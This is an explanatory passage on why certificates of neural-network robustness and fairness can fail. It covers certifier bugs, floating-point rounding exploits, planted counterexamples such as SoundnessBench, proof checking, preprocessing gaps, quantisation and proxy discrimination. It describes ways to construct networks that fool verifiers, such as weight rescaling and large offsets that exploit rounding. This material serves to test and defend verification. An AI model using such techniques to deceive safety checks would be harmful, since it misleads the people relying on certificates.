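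3. If the weights are around 10⁻³⁸, rounding can turn the bound into 0, and the program then certifies every prediction at every distance.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first fault by training an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. This hardly affects the network's true sensitivity, but the certifier certified 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

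The certifier would still be unsound with the bugs fixed, because it computes norms by the power method, which approaches the true value from below. The estimates may also never reach that value. For example, if a layer leaves x1 unchanged and multiplies x2 by 10, and the starting change is in x1 alone, every estimate is 1, while the norm is 10.

Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is an upper bound on the norm, and multiplying a weight table by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) squares the norm. The program can therefore multiply, compute the bound for the new table, and take one extra square root for each multiplication. For the first layer of the test network's ReLU part, the bounds after zero, one and two multiplications are 2.449, 2.300 and 2.2884, and the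 true norm is about 2.2882.

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a written specification. It comes with a proof that whenever it certifies a prediction, every input within the stated distance gets the same class. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts. The program computes with exact fractions.

Certifying a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network, but computing the bounds beforehand takes about 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for one that recognises everyday objects. The sound version certifies almost as many predictions as the unsound one (95.74% compared with 95.76% for digits), so its main drawback for these networks was the extra computing time.

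### When the network rounds

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds at almost every step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can systematically search for inputs where this rounding makes a verifier's claim false.

Murray later tested the Dafny certifier the same way in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none among the test images at distances that matter in practice, such as 0.3 for digits.

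Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost completely cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.03 disappears when the computer adds it to a million, and subtracting the million doesn't restore it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, he found an image within 0.3 that the network classified differently. The same change to the network for everyday objects produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

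Murray's own certifier also requires the winning class to lead by enough to cover rounding errors, and it rejects every false certificate he had found. The share of certified images falls only from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for everyday objects. Measuring the network's behaviour at higher precision raises the share for everyday objects to 32.95%, but the method certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

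Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is a Python program without a formal proof. A user must currently choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the network and unverified code that allows for it. The unverified code seems safer for networks from an untrusted source, because an attacker can make the rounding errors large.

### Giving a verifier false claims

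General verifiers are much larger programs, so they have more room for bugs. One way to find these bugs is to run a verifier on a claim known to be false. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearby ones correctly. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, all of which strong attacks had failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug.

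Three well-known verifiers failed: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on the same networks because they share a software library that had a bug. In layers that average small windows of an image, the library always moved the window by its full width, even when the network specified a different step. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

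The annual competition also catches errors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. An early prototype had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 questions, had one. A false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed.

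Counterexamples need careful checking too. Earlier competitions accepted some whose inputs broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly.

### Proofs that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how a verifier can record its proof, so that a user can check the proof instead of trusting the verifier. The verifier records its case splits as a tree. In each final case, every ReLU that matters has a fixed state, so only linear equations and bounds remain. The verifier then records a multiplier for each equation and bound, chosen so that the multiplied equations and bounds add up to a contradiction.

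*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A network's output is y = 2b − a, where a and b come from ReLU units, and the claim is that y never reaches 4. When the unit behind b is inactive, b ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0. Doubling the first limit and subtracting the second gives 2b − a ≤ 0, so y can't be 4 or more. Checking the multipliers, here 2 and −1, takes only a little arithmetic, though finding them may take a long search. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the tree of cases starts from the right network and claim.

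If rounding caused an error in the verifier's proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning. A slower solver with exact arithmetic can then prove that one case again, and its proof can replace the faulty part.

The checker could also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker uses rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved its central step correct. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the old one. They have left a complete proof that the new checker never accepts a false claim for future work.

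Few verifiers can write such proofs yet, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shrink them so the approach can handle larger problems. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach to bound propagation, treating outside solvers as untrusted and checking their bounds in Lean, a proof assistant. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a reader should ask whether a certificate comes with a proof file and which program checked it.

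### A proof about something else

A correct proof covers only the inputs and the program it describes. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) use the term *precondition* for the condition that defines the covered inputs. Suppose a proof shows that a network ignores age between 18 and 100, but the application form stores a missing age as 999. A unit that computes ReLU(age − 100) outputs 0 throughout the certified range but 899 for an applicant whose age is missing. The remedy is to test every real input against the precondition and count the failures.

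Preprocessing can also bring back an input that the network ignores. Suppose the code that feeds the test network first subtracts the average of the three features, m, from each of them. The network still computes its first input plus 10 times its second, but the whole system now computes

(x1 − m) + 10·(x2 − m) = x1 + 10·x2 − 11m.

Since m contains x3/3, raising x3 by 1 lowers the output by 11/3, or about 3.7. The certificate is still true of the network, but the system as a whole depends on x3. Changing x3 in the raw data and running the whole system would show this.

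The network may also have changed since the proof. Wiring certificates still hold if the weights change, but other proofs may not. *Quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, can invalidate them. Suppose an input reaches the output by two paths that contribute 2 · 0.34 and −0.68, so its effect is 0. Rounding these weights to one decimal place changes the effect to 2 · 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, can change every weight.

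A certificate should therefore include a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. If the hashes differ, the old proof can still be useful. As with certified circuits, if a verifier shows that the old and new networks' outputs never differ by more than δ, an input that the old network ignored can change the new one's output by at most 2δ. Such comparisons are easier to specify in the competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, because it allows claims about several networks at once.

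The same weights can produce different outputs on different computers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while in double precision it comes to 1. The order of additions can also change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave normally in one environment and misbehave in another, whatever the input. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

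Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't compute exactly. A certificate should therefore specify the number format, software and hardware it covers. For example, Murray ran his networks in a simple single-threaded program because TensorFlow replaces some very small numbers with 0, which his main theory doesn't account for.

### A true claim that misses the purpose

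A model can ignore a protected attribute and still treat the groups very differently, because other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender's 1,000 applicants live in two postcodes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 |
| South | 50 | 450 |

The model approves everyone in the north and rejects everyone in the south. It never reads the group field, so a certificate that it doesn't use this field is true for all inputs. But it approves 90% of group A and only 10% of group B. Removing the postcode might not fix this if the name of an applicant's school reveals the same information.

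Such substitutes can be hard to spot. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that standard image networks could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays, the networks' scores for separating the groups ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is available to a diagnostic network, though not that any particular network uses it.

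One reply is to define use more broadly. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness*, which asks whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. Unlike the two-copy test, this also changes everything that group membership would have affected. If membership influences where people live, many members of group A would have lived in the south had they belonged to group B, so the lender's model fails this test. But the answer depends on a theory of what group membership causes, and the lender usually can't tell from its data alone whether that theory is right.

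Datta and colleagues, also in 2017, looked inside the program instead. They defined *proxy use* as an intermediate result that is closely associated with the protected attribute and influences the output, such as the lender's test for a northern postcode. Applying this definition doesn't require a theory of why the groups live apart, but someone has to decide how close the association must be to count.

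Another reply is to test how well anyone could guess the group from the model's inputs or decisions. Here, guessing A for every approved applicant and B for every rejected one is right 900 times out of 1,000. If two groups are the same size and their approval rates differ by g, the best guess from the decision alone is right with probability (1 + g)/2. With g = 0.8, this is 90%.

Guessing an applicant's group from the inputs tests whether the model could infer it, but a tester has to guess from the decisions to check whether they reveal it. If the lender based its decisions only on an income figure unrelated to group, the postcode would still reveal the group, but the decisions wouldn't. With many inputs, the tester has to train a second model to guess the group, and if that model fails, a better one might still succeed.

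### Questions to ask

The answers below are for the digit network that Tobler and colleagues certified.

1. *What exactly does the certificate claim?* For each certified image, no image within a straight-line distance of 0.3 gets a different class. This limits the combined effect of all 784 pixels, and doesn't show that the network ignores any of them.
2. *Which inputs does it cover?* It covers the surroundings of 9,574 of the 10,000 test images. Each new image needs its own check.
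3. *Which program does it cover?* It covers a network with eight hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, no added constants and exact arithmetic. For the 32-bit version, the relevant figure is Murray's 95.50%. Any code that crops or rescales the image is outside the proof.
4. *What does the reader have to trust?* The reader has to trust Dafny, its compiler, the mathematical facts that the proof assumes, and whoever loaded the weights.
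5. *Does the claim serve the purpose?* It does if the concern is faint noise. Spread evenly, a distance of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by about 0.011, or less than three of the 255 steps from black to white. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel usually changes the image far more than that. The certificate also doesn't show that the class is right, and only 95.40% of the test images are both certified and correctly classified.
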